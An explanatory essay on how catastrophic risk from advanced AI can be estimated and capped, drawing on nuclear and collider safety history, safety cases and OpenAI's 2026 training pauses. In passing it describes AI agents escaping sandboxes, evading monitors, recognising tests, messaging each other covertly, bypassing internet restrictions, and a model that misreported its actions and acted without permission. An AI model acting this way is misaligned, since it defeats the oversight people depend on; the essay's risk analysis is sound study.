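Teller and two other physicists set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast nuclear reactions would heat the air with how fast hot electrons would radiate the heat away, since a reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. Where they didn't know a value, they chose one that made ignition more likely, and they still found that the air would always lose heat faster than it gained it. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could have reached the temperatures where it was smallest. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

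They were not completely certain. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that they allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The three-in-a-million risk often attributed to the physicists comes from an interview that Compton gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. He reportedly told her that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, since the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability and no basis for one. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested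 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Decades earlier, Bethe had written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Horgan instead gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he probably did say what Buck reported. If so, he was willing to accept a risk of up to about three in a million of destroying the world in order to get the bomb during the war.

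AI developers have no agreed theory of the failure they fear. The physicists could reduce their question to whether one rate exceeded another, and they could cover much of what they didn't know with pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has a similar test for whether training will produce a model that tries to take power, so developers often can't tell which assumptions would be pessimistic. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem the physicists didn't have with nitrogen.

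### Adding up chains of events

Without such a theory, engineers can still break a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, is common in the nuclear industry. The engineers list the events that could start an accident, work out which safeguards would have to fail, multiply the probabilities along each path to disaster, and add up the results.

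Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes, for example, monitoring software that OpenAI introduced in 2026. The software reads a model's internal activity as it produces each token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity that triggered it.

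Suppose an assessor gives the following invented probabilities for one training run:

- Agents try to break out of their sandbox (10%).
- The sandbox fails if they try (2%).
- The monitors miss the breakout (10%).
- If the monitors do catch it, staff fail to stop the agents in time (5%).

There are two paths to harm, one in which the monitors miss the breakout and one in which staff respond too late. The total is

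0.10 × 0.02 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.00029,

or about one in 3,400. The calculation also helps the company decide what to improve. Perfect staff would lower the risk by less than a third, while a sandbox that failed half as often would halve it.

These probabilities have to be conditional, like Carlsmith's, because a model clever enough to break out may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of all successful breakouts instead of a tenth, the risk rises to about one in 950.

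A long chain of conditions may also give less protection than its length suggests. Kent describes the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven could produce a "killer strangelet", a particle that would convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. Five things had to be true for this to happen. Physicists had convincing arguments against the first three, but the last two added little protection because they would have been plausible if the first three were true.

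The method's most serious weakness is that assessors can include only the paths they think of. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. An assessment of OpenAI's sandbox in early 2026 might have left out the possibility that agents would send each other messages through a package registry.

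### What a clean test record can establish

Developers could instead test the whole system many times and count the failures. Suppose n independent tests all pass. If the true chance of failure per test is p, a perfect record has probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n.

Developers need about three million tests without a failure to show that the risk is below one in a million. If OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 coding tasks had produced no serious misbehaviour, it would have shown only that the rate of such misbehaviour was below about one in 18,000. Tests of whole training runs are even harder to accumulate, because a company that completed 100 large runs a year would need 30,000 years to reach three million.

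The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they don't if the model recognises them.

Physicists assessing the risk from the Brookhaven collider could use evidence from nature, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence. Cosmic rays have caused collisions similar to the collider's on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. According to Kent, physicists used this to show that ten years of collisions at Brookhaven had at most a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth, or at most two in 100 billion under less cautious assumptions.

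Kent warns against treating such a bound as an estimate. A bound of one in 100,000 is consistent with no risk at all, and it is also consistent with a risk just below one in 100,000. Another group of physicists calculated a bound of two in 100 million for ten years of operation and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But that is 50 million periods of ten years, and

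50,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 1.

Their result therefore didn't rule out a high chance of destroying the Earth at some point during those 500 million years.

### Errors in the analysis itself

Even a careful analysis may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the risk if it has made no serious mistake. The full risk is

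P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, has a 1% chance of being wrong, and would leave a 1% risk if it were wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so refining the one in a million would achieve nothing.

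A 1% chance of a serious mistake isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. One analysis of the strangelet danger needed about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives the argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety argument. People can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed.

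The correction is probably larger for AI, because many researchers think a disaster is quite likely if the safety argument for a superintelligence is wrong, whereas there is no particular reason to expect one if the safety argument for a collider is wrong. If a wrong argument about a superintelligence meant a 10% risk of disaster, the figure in the example would be one in a thousand.

One objection is that a mistake could just as easily make the reported risk too high. Ord and colleagues reply that when a report gives an extremely low figure, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe should become less certain. A small chance of error makes little difference to an estimate like Hubinger's, which is already above 10%.

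A second, independent argument can help a great deal. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only once in 10,000 cases, and the risk in the first example falls to about two in a million. Physicists did something similar when people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them easier to rule out, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Developers who use copies of one model to check an AI's safety can't count on the checks being independent.

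### Safety cases

A developer can put this kind of evidence into a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

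A safety case starts with a specific claim, such as "agents in this training run will not attack outside computers". The developer divides the claim into parts. It might argue that agents rarely try to attack, that the sandbox contains them if they do, and that staff can stop them if it doesn't. Each part needs evidence, such as a record of security experts' attempts to break the sandbox. A reviewer can dispute a particular part, for example by asking whether those experts were as skilled as the model. A safety case can include a probability but doesn't have to.

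On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

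The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists OpenAI's proposed safeguards. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and use partly trained versions of the new model to attack their own sandboxes. They should keep agents' records where nobody can alter them, and a serious alert should be able to pause a run automatically. OpenAI also recommends penalising models that exploit the test environment, though Christiano fears such penalties may teach models to hide what they are doing. To reduce that danger, OpenAI would hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders.

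Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers' performance reviews would cover the safety case and the response to any incident. This would give them a personal reason to take safety seriously, but they would all still work for a company that wants the model. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so the company would have to decide separately whether to use or release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards for those stages.

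### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already stopped some work without an agreed figure for acceptable risk. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security attributes this to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. The company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before it proceeded, which leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

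In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Soon afterwards it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Altman called the cancellation a normal product decision, made because the model would not have been good for users.

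OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 partly by comparison with its predecessor. This is easier than estimating absolute risk, and it caught a model that had become worse. But a model only slightly safer than a dangerous predecessor would also pass.

A pause also sets a company back, and how far depends on what its rivals do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether its rivals applied similar standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

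### A fixed ceiling on risk

A regulator could forbid any project whose risk is above a set level. Transformer quotes Stuart Russell as saying that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to bring its risk down to the level people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. If the risk were 10% today, a millionfold reduction would bring it to one in ten million.

Kent argues for a much stricter limit, in which the yearly risk of global catastrophe would have to be below about one in a quadrillion (10^−15) to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, even if future generations are given no weight. The cap of 1% a month for each company, which the AI Futures Project used as an example, is at the other extreme.

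Kent wants people to agree on the limit before anyone proposes a risky experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in the experiment. In the collider's case, the safety reviewers first said that a bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but the US government had already approved the experiment, partly on the basis of their original paper.

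The main objection to a ceiling on risk is that developers can't show they have met a low one. A limit of one in ten million would require 30 million realistic tests without a failure, or an analysis with almost no chance of being wrong. In practice, that limit would ban superintelligence until someone finds a much better theory of alignment. A limit of one in 1,000 would require only 3,000 such tests, but with 8.2 billion people at risk, it would allow an expected 8.2 million deaths. Some people would accept a ban for these reasons. Others object that a ceiling ignores the lives AI might save.

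### Weighing costs and benefits

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the methods that economists use for other dangers. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average person, more than a year of American GDP per head. If s is the share of GDP that a country should spend on reducing the risk, then

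s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests a cautious value of 0.01. He assumes a 1% risk and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 times a year's consumption. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP. His fuller model gives 15.8% under its main assumptions, though spending can be pointless if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

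That calculation assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. In 2024 Jones asked how large a risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster economic growth, and found that the answer depends heavily on whether AI also helps people live longer. A simplified calculation with his 2025 values shows why. If 40 more years of life are worth 180 years' consumption, each year is worth 4.5. Jones assumes that each extra dollar matters less to a richer person, and under his formula even unlimited wealth could raise the value of a year only to 5.5. The highest risk worth taking for wealth alone is therefore

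1 − 4.5/5.5 ≈ 18%.

If AI instead doubled the years people had left, it would double the value of their lives, and a 50% risk could be worth taking even without extra wealth.

The acceptable risk therefore depends on benefits that are about as uncertain as the danger. Under this calculation, as in Bostrom's timing model, a gamble with everyone's life is also acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, even though most people never agreed to it. A company that does the calculation itself has a further bias, because it keeps much of the profit while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

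### Putting the burden of proof on developers

OpenAI wrote in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. InfoCom reported a more general proposal from Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on 1 December. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these requirements.

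OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 0.20 would have a perplexity of 1/0.20 = 5, and one that gave it 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next level.

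Critics of this approach say it would prohibit almost everything, since nobody can prove that an action is completely safe. Ord and colleagues consider the same objection to their own argument, using the example of dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two tiny risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the claimed risks of AI are far from tiny. It also compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch in 1986 even though they had no large trials to give them reliable odds.

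These replies justify asking AI developers for more evidence than people ask of someone who drops a pencil, but they don't settle how much more. Requiring proof would ban developers from making today's language models superintelligent, as a very low ceiling would. Requiring only what a company's own managers find convincing would hardly constrain anyone. An outside reviewer could set a standard in between, but would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the burden of proof can't entirely replace the other two rules.

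### When better safety makes developers bolder

Whichever rule developers follow, a new safety technique can change their decisions as well as their models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a company launches it this year, and this is frightening enough that there is only a 10% chance of a launch. The total risk for the year is 2%. A new technique then cuts the danger of a launch to 5%, and the company becomes 80% likely to go ahead. The total risk doubles:

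0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The technique made a launch four times safer but eight times more likely, so it doubled the total risk. This is called risk compensation. The total risk would have fallen if the chance of a launch had risen less than fourfold.

Rivalry can make the effect stronger. If the danger of a launch falls by 10% a year and there is a 0.1% yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, then under Binder's rule for when to launch, people should wait until the danger is about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch once the danger fell to about 9%. If a technique lowered the danger from 15% to 8%, that government would launch at once. Without the technique, it would have waited about five years, and other countries could have used that time to negotiate.

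The danger is greatest when confidence in a safety method grows faster than its reliability. Altman and Brockman want to permit more capable models as trust in safety methods grows. If a method removes half of the risk but developers believe it removes 90%, they may accept a model that is five times as risky as they think.
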